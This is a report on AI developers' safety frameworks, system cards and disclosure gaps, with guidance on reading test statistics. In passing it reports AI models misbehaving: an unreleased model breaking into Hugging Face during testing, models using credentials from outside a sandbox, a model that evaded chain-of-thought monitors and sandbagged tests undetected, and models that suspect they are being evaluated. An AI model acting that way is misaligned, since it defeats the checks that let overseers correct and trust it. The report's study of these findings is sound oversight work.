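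OpenAI also lists "research categories", which it studies without requiring particular safeguards for them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, they include autonomous replication, bypassing safety mechanisms, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Some of these are close to what Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers.

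A framework's wording about safeguards matters as much as its list of risks. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) considers the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to Anthropic's phrase "strong argument".

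Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and asked whether a model would uniquely enable a particular catastrophe. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the framework's "critical" level if it could not reduce the risk. xAI's framework, also from 2025, set more numerical limits. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check such figures, but a precise limit may still be lenient, as the limit on dishonesty shows.

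### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's framework no longer describes everything the company does. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, The Next Web). OpenAI said the text, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

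The company had already adopted a stricter rule requiring automatic monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for all models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost, which makes the rule more specific and more expensive than most commitments in the published framework.

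OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by the beginning of December 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, offers initial guidelines and says the company is "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release, and says the company should train frontier models without live internet access. These may be better safeguards than the 2025 framework calls for, but OpenAI has spread them across several posts, and it is hard to tell which are lasting rules and which describe current practice.

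Some developers also have a second document for legal purposes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. The legal document is in some respects wider than the Preparedness Framework, since it includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic also addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. Someone who reads only a company's best-known framework may therefore miss duties that a regulator could enforce.

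### How the frameworks score against other industries

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored the text of twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate, state what level of capability would make them pause development, or search systematically for unknown dangers. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice from each existing framework would score 52%. Even the best-scoring company could therefore have gained 17 points by adopting its rivals' practices, so the low scores don't come only from an impossible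 standard.

Compared with safety standards in other industries, AI safety frameworks most notably lack a measurable limit on risk. Aviation regulators, for instance, expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and an engineer can argue about whether a design meets that limit. If an AI developer promises only to keep risk "acceptable" or make a "strong argument", nobody can show that it has broken that promise.

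But aircraft makers can estimate such small probabilities because they have long records of how parts fail. AI developers have no comparable data on how often a model will help someone make a weapon, and a number based on guesswork could give false confidence. In its September post, OpenAI treats the rigorous safety cases of aviation and nuclear power as a distant goal because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of AI capability. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt any precise figure, but it doesn't explain why companies rarely say what would make them pause.

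A document's score may also differ from the score a company's conduct would earn, because a developer might do careful work that it never writes down, or promise a great deal and ignore it. The results also depend on how Stelling and colleagues weighted their criteria, and the assessment came before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026.

### The withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if safeguards fell behind, and every version of its policy up to 2.2 retained that promise, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and that security wasn't ready,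 Anthropic would pause training until it was.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, all involving a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

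Critics argued that Anthropic had broken a promise that other people relied on. Employees may have joined because of it, and policymakers may have trusted the company more. Anthropic had encouraged that trust. In version 2.2, it said it hoped the policy would be a prototype for other companies and might inform regulation. According to GovAI, such frameworks did become a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. When Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy in October 2024, it assured readers that it was "maintaining our commitment" on training and deployment. The critics can also point out that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and the risk of losing ground to competitors was obvious from the start.

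Anthropic argues that the promise would not have made the world safer. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. On this view, withdrawing a promise in advance is more honest than leaving it published and breaking it in a crisis.

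The argument is persuasive if rivals would carry on regardless and if Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more good than harm. The second condition is hard to establish, because a leading developer also pressures its rivals to move faster. Every developer can also reason the same way. If they all do, none pauses, even if each would prefer that they all paused.

Other companies had already reserved similar freedom. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and would publicly acknowledge the change. Google DeepMind had warned in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Anthropic had also said, in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, that it might lower its required safeguards if a reckless competitor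 reached a threshold first. Anthropic's earlier promise was therefore weaker than its summary implied, but still firmer than what replaced it.

Anthropic addresses the collective action problem by making some of its promises conditional on what competitors do. These promises can work only if developers know a good deal about one another's safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply. This is a strong argument for developers to publish information about their safeguards. It is also a reason to doubt disclosures that nobody has verified, since a company can't safely slow down because of a rival's unsupported claims.

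OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which somewhat weakened its competitive position. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company later called for common standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account that draws on TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI suggested comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It published figures for its own models, but these came from internal code, so outsiders could not verify them.

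Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any security incidents. It had said in version 3.1 of its safety framework that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The delay shows that a developer may pause without a formal commitment, but outsiders could not have counted on it and would have had no grounds to complain if it hadn't happened.

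### How far publication restrains changes

Anthropic publishes each version of its safety framework, so outsiders can see when it relaxes a rule. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In the same update, it extended the deadline to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from a few employees who might steal the model.

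Each of these changes may have been justified, and some of Anthropic's other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports. But Anthropic relaxed several limits when they were about to matter, which should worry anyone who relies on the policy. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then a threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one for automated research, although the new threshold for misaligned systems took over part of the old one's purpose.

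Because Anthropic published its policy, outsiders can compare the versions, find these changes, and use them to embarrass the company, warn its customers or argue for legislation. But Anthropic needed only its board's approval to make the changes, and critics of version 3.0 did not get the old promise restored.

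## What does a system card contain, and how should its results be read?

In a system card, a developer applies its safety framework to one model and reports many other tests. Most pages contain scores, but the developer's decisions about how to release the model depend on its judgement of those scores. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, is a good example of how recent cards are organised. Seven weeks later, the company released a newer model in two versions, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Some results for the newer model help explain the older card.

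### Misuse and refusals

Anthropic tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. The two results should be read together, because a model could score perfectly on the first test by refusing everything. Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. It handled single harmful requests slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly when people asked about illegal substances. In longer conversations it improved on biological weapons but got worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. Anthropic calls its performance on the standard tests "broadly comparable" to Opus 5's. That is a reasonable summary, but a reader concerned mainly about stalking would need the separate result for tracking and surveillance.

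Other tests evaluate the model as an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 was the most willing to help with legitimate security work and the least likely to refuse malicious requests. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

Test results for a model and for the product built on it can differ greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports both for a set of difficult biology prompts. The model responded acceptably 48.1% of the time on its own and 92.3% of the time with the automated monitors that can interrupt a conversation. An ordinary user faces the whole system, but someone who stole the model would face only its own refusals. Even with the monitors, 7.7% of responses broke the rules, compared with 2.6% for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking. Converting success rates to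 failure rates often makes such differences clearer, because 92.3% and 97.4% look similar even though the first system fails about three times as often.

### Dangerous capabilities

In the next group of tests, Anthropic compares the model with the thresholds in its framework. It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Its main reason for placing Opus 5.5 below CB-2 is that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. A reader who wants to check this reasoning also needs the Mythos 5.1 card.

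Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic had judged Opus 5 in much the same way in July. He thought the method made sense, though he disliked the company's reliance on impressions where its tests of autonomy had become too easy. The comparison saves work, but if Anthropic was wrong about the first model, it will repeat the mistake with every model it judges to be similar.

Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes more of the evidence behind a CB-2 decision. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on a research task involving either rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In the rare earths group, 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 13 of 16 in the bacteriophage group. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3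 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often mistook minor variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. The participants' opinions are also fairly weak evidence, because participants can only guess how they would have done without the model. A comparison group working without it would be more informative.

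Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the card. It also sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel ways to attack, but this conclusion, unlike the summary of test scores, depends on how hard Anthropic looked for signs of that ability.

How a writer expresses a change also affects how large it looks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers a test with 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, of which Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. This difference can be expressed as a gain of 8.3 percentage points, a 10.2% relative increase in vulnerabilities found, or a 44% reduction in vulnerabilities missed.

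The third area is AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in its pace of development. The case was much closer for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that AI was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted their calculation 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. The estimate was therefore too imprecise to show whether progress had doubled, and Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

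Anthropic decided in the card that the threshold had not been met. The next day, it disclosed that it had met the threshold in an update to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Its policy applies when it observes or expects the acceleration, and it based the later decision on what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development apply only beyond it. Someone who read the card but not the S-1 update would have misunderstood the company's position.

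### Alignment tests

Anthropic's broadest alignment test is an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated situations. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model until then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The company had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

In one later test, Anthropic put models in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and deliberately left ways out of it. Most of the roughly 1,800 tasks were impossible to solve without escaping, so a well-behaved model would fail them. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The large falls are clearly more than chance, but the difference between the last two models is about four tasks, so they are best treated as equal.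 None of these figures measures how often a model would escape in normal use, where it would rarely have such a strong incentive to do so. Anthropic also acknowledges that its newest models express more suspicion that they are being tested, which makes their ordinary behaviour harder to predict.

### Outside testing and the overall judgement

A system card may include a summary by an outside tester, and the terms of the test deserve as much attention as the result. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tried it on five tasks. METR was not paid. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. METR considered whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so. It did not aim to check compliance with any particular threshold or to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic writes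 that outside testing was "consistent with" its own conclusion about AI research, and METR's limited test supports no stronger claim.

In June, OpenAI had given METR more material for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR (2026) also warned that its estimate of how long a task Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating, so readers need to know the scoring rule to interpret the estimate.

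Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from misalignment at "low" for Opus 5.5. The rating is based on an argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), not on any single test. The argument uses eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm.

Anthropic updated this argument claim by claim for Mythos 5.2. It accepted that better covert abilities had weakened several supporting claims, but thought the remaining evidence was strong enough. Mowshowitz likes this way of reporting changes and, for now, mostly agrees with the conclusion, but he worries that Anthropic could dismiss one small change after another until the original argument no longer holds.

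### How OpenAI and Google report similar tests

OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-6 Astra and a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The summary contains very few figures. It gives no overall rating of the risk from misalignment, although Anthropic gives one, and it does not estimate how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research.

It does cover in unusual detail whether people can still monitor the model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to hide from the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without them detecting it. OpenAI deserves credit for putting this unflattering result in the summary.

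It also makes one of the better results harder to interpret. In a simulation OpenAI ran with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Real tasks probably give a better idea of ordinary behaviour than Anthropic's sandbox, but they offer fewer incentives to misbehave. If the flags came partly from monitors that read the chain of thought, some of the improvement could be due to Astra revealing less there. OpenAI's evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it asked the model to evade monitoring, so this may explain only a small part of the improvement.

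When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it split the material between a short model card and a separate report on the critical capability levels in its framework. The report contained most of the evidence on harmful manipulation and other dangers, so anyone who read only the model card would have missed it.

### One result from threshold to conclusion

OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.5 Instant and biological weapons is easy to follow because the card includes comparisons with human experts. The threshold is "High", which OpenAI's framework defines as meaningful help for people with basic technical training who want to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI can't test this directly without helping someone make a weapon, so it measures skills such a person would need.

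TroubleshootingBench, one of four biology tests OpenAI ran on GPT-5.5 Instant, measures whether a model can work out why a laboratory experiment failed. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing any published ones enough that a model could not look them up. For each procedure, they wrote three questions that introduced a realistic mistake and described the result. Twelve other experts took the test. OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored below it.

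| Test | Questions | Human comparison | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | Median expert: 22.1% | Above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, on errors in common laboratory procedures | 108 | Expert consensus: 54% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge, on facts that usually come from experience | Not given | Expert consensus: 80% | Just above if refusals count as correct, otherwise below |
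| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% | Below |

Of the four tests in this table, the model clearly beat its human comparison in one and fell short in two. The result of the fourth depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. OpenAI nevertheless treated the model as High and applied the corresponding safeguards. It gives no rule for combining the four results, so this decision goes beyond the measurements and is a judgement. The judgement is probably cautious, since wrongly adding safeguards is much less harmful than wrongly leaving them out.

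Earlier choices also affected the result. OpenAI compared the model with the median expert in one test and with a much better-than-average expert in another. With only twelve people, an 80th-percentile score depends on a few individuals, and a different dozen might have produced a noticeably higher or lower threshold. The scores still have some use, because a model that scored far above all four comparisons would be more worrying than one that scored far below them.

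OpenAI had less evidence for its conclusion about AI self-improvement. Early in the section on dangerous capabilities, it writes that evaluations of the finished model indicate no plausible chance of reaching High in this area. Eight pages later, it explains that it did not run the self-improvement tests because GPT-5.5 Instant was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several general measures. The inference is sensible, but a reader of the first passage would naturally assume that OpenAI had run those tests.

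### Small numbers and repeated attempts

A model that never fails a test may still fail in use. Suppose it responds safely to 300 independent prompts. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate much above 1% is therefore unlikely, but the test can't rule out lower rates. In general, zero failures in *n* independent trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. At a 1% failure rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 harmful responses.

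GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1.000 on a set of synthetic cybersecurity prompts, but OpenAI does not give the number of prompts. If there were 100, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. If there were 3,000, it could be only as high as about 0.1%. These limits assume that the prompts differ enough to count as independent. Three hundred versions of the same ten questions may provide little more evidence than the ten questions alone.

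Repeated attempts can make a rare success look common. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. A model that solves a task 5% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI measures success over a different number of attempts in each of three cybersecurity tests. In capture-the-flag exercises, where the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, it reports success within 12 attempts. In CVE-Bench, a test on vulnerable web applications, it reports success on a single attempt. In its "cyber range" of simulated networks, the model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt at every task would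 score about 46%, 5% and 56% on the three tests, solely because the number of attempts differs.

Different numbers of attempts can suit different threats. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, but one who must avoid detection needs a model that works reliably, which is why OpenAI uses single attempts in CVE-Bench. Scores are comparable only when the number of attempts is the same, and a reader can't convert an average score from one number of attempts to another. A model that averages 5% on single attempts might have a small chance of solving each task, or it might always solve one task in 20 and never solve the rest. Allowing ten attempts per task would raise the score in the first case but leave it at 5% in the second.

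Repeated failure can be misleading too. If a model fails a scenario in all 16 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 17% (the 3/*n* rule, which is less accurate for small numbers, gives 19%). GPT-5.5 Instant failed a basic exercise in controlling a compromised computer but passed an expanded version of it, which may have been partly luck. The range has only 13 scenarios, so each one changes the total score by 7.7 percentage points.

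For larger tests, a reader can estimate the margin of error as 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. On the 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench, a score near 36% has a margin of about 8 points. The true margin is probably larger, because the questions come in groups of three about the same procedure. A model that scores 32% may therefore be no worse than one that scores 36%.

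### Comparing a model with its predecessor

System cards usually compare a new model with an older one from the same company. OpenAI made this comparison for GPT-5.5 Instant using deliberately difficult prompts, without the product's other safeguards. Each score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in percentage points |
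|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4* |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 |

Before comparing scores across cards, a reader should check whether the category names have changed. OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" but kept the same test. "Hate" now includes the former "harassment" category, so a reader should not compare the new score with the "hate" score in an older card. OpenAI updated the older models' scores in the new card for the comparison, so those are the right ones to use.

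The asterisks are harder to interpret, because the score for hate fell by more than the score for sexual content, yet only the fall for sexual content is marked. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which the two models' results differed. Suppose the new model did worse on 12 prompts and better on 4. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit for significance. If it did worse on 30 and better on 10, the proportions would be the same, but chance would produce such a split only about 0.2% of the time. A smaller fall can therefore be significant if the test has more prompts.

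OpenAI describes the six unmarked categories as "comparable", which it defines as not significantly different. But a test with few prompts can easily miss a real decline. Asterisks can also appear by chance. With eight independent comparisons and no real changes, the chance of at least one false asterisk would be about 34%, by the same formula as for repeated attempts. The 16-point fall for gore is probably too large to be due to chance.

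A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could overlook a steady decline. The full table includes GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant, and the scores for sexual content involving minors fell with every release, from 0.924 to 0.908, 0.845 and finally 0.810. The last drop is small and has no asterisk, but over the whole period the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19%. The prompts are difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

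### What changes after publication

A system card describes a model and its safeguards at launch, and both can change soon afterwards. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, and planned to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of older models and may differ from the scores it published when those models launched.

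Developers also revise cards after publishing them. OpenAI (2026) records in the change log for its full Astra card that it revised the results of a health test on 22 September, 19 days after launch, because it had set up the test wrongly. It added Astra's results on new versions of some alignment tests the same day. Anthropic changed one score in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also reworded its description of an earlier commitment to cover future "frontier models" instead of all future models above a certain level of capability. Anthropic explains in the card's change log that it did this to match the wording of the original commitment. Anyone who quotes a card should therefore note which version they used.

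OpenAI tried to solve part of this problem in May 2025 with its safety evaluations hub, a web page where it planned to periodically update test results for models already in use. The hub covered harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), attempts to get around safeguards, and conflicts between instructions. It supplemented the system cards and included only some of their tests.

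It is unclear whether OpenAI still maintains the hub. The GPT-5.5 Instant card of May 2026 does not mention it, but includes updated scores for three older models alongside those of the new one. New cards can partly replace the hub in this way, but they stop covering a model once OpenAI no longer uses it as a baseline, even if people still use it.

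## Which developers publish, and what do their reports leave out?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks and publish test results for their leading models. Many competitors publish much less, and some large developers have no framework. Even the fullest reports tend to omit details that an outside expert would need to check or repeat a test.

### Who has a safety framework

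METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, in an edition that predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Nine are American or American-owned: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere in Canada, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea.

The list includes no Chinese company and omits Mistral, the best-known AI developer in the European Union. In the summer of 2026, reviewers for the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assessed nine developers, noted that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published framework, and they urged Mistral to publish one.

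A developer with a framework may still report little about how it applies the framework. xAI has had one since 2025, but the same reviewers found no data on automated AI research in its evaluations. They also found no procedure linking threshold breaches to release decisions.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025, three leading developers released models with a late safety report or none. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. Google had labelled its first release experimental, and OpenAI said it published no card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google had decided for itself what counted as a release, and OpenAI what counted as a frontier model, so by their own definitions neither had failed to publish a report it owed.

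All three have published more since. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a model card and a report on its framework's thresholds. OpenAI now issues cards for some models that are not its most capable, such as GPT-5.5 Instant. xAI publishes some tests for dangerous capabilities, with the gaps the institute's reviewers described.

A model card published after release still helps researchers, but by then people are using the model and critics can no longer influence the decision to release it. The delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't recall the copies.

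### A count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, made the most systematic count of missing safety results in October 2026. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters story, reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. A result was available at or before launch for only nine, or 1.1%. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably came with some statement about safety that did not qualify as a result.

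To qualify, a developer had to publish a specific finding about a named model, such as one on harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). A general claim that the company had trained the model to be safe did not count. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the study, adds that developers published results for 16 releases after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. That leaves six of the 31 without a stated date.

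SemiAnalysis's percentages are lower than they would be if it had counted only major models. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the total includes 741 product models and 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's results as covering its other sizes and versions. If a developer tested its flagship, published the results, and then released the model in eight more sizes, it would have one disclosure in nine releases, or 11%, while a developer that did the same testing but released only the flagship would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the companies by these shares because the companies name and number their versions differently.

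Being strict makes sense because a smaller version may refuse fewer harmful requests than the flagship. But most of those small versions pose little risk of catastrophe, and the count starts in 2021, before OpenAI had issued its first system card, so any developer would have some empty years on this measure. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for major launches, so they would probably do better, but this study doesn't show by how much.

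Three of the findings depend less on the number of minor releases. Antipov reports that 93% of the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, had no published safety results. Only three of the nine documents available at launch covered cyberattacks or biological risks. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest. This last finding does not depend on how many models the developers released, and it is the most worrying in the study.

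None of this shows how much testing the companies do in private. DeepSeek, for instance, states in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and has internal systems for managing risk. Arab48 points out that such a description is not a result that readers can connect to a particular model. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and rated nine as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT anonymised most of the results in its later research report, so a customer choosing between models would learn little from them.

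Foreign governments can fill part of the gap when a developer releases its model's weights. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks. GLM-5.2's safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models tested for comparison, but it seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. An open-weight model with no safety report may therefore be easier for outsiders to investigate than a closed model with a long report, although outsiders can only start once the weights are released.

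China's rules give developers little reason to publish more. The latest version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, warns of models that deceive their evaluators or conceal what they can do, but it imposes no requirements based on how capable a model is.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 indicators to see what they disclose beyond safety tests. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Examples include the main sources of licensed training data, the energy used for training, and the evaluation of a risk before release. The researchers specified in advance what a company must disclose to satisfy each indicator.

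The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index contacted 23 companies and scored 13: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI. It asked each company to submit a report on its own practices. For six companies, including Anthropic, the index compiled the information itself, partly using AI agents whose findings were checked by hand. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive, or just that it spent little time answering the questions.

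The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just over 40 in 2025. The rise partly reflects a change of method. In 2023 the researchers relied on information that was already public, but in 2024 they invited companies to disclose new information in their submissions. This was a modest success for the index, as companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

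The fall is harder to interpret because the two averages come from different indicators and different companies. Wan and colleagues substantially changed the indicators for 2025, adding some on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. They also added companies that did badly, such as xAI, which scored 14.

Some companies seem to have become less open. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. New questions alone could explain a small drop, but they don't explain why Meta and Mistral fell so much further than competitors who faced the same questions. The clearest evidence is disclosures that a company made one year and dropped the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon the training emitted. In 2025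 it did not, even though it was among the three highest scorers.

A developer that shares its model's weights does not necessarily share much else. Among developers that release open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Among the closed developers, Anthropic satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except those for a scheme to reward people who report flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data.

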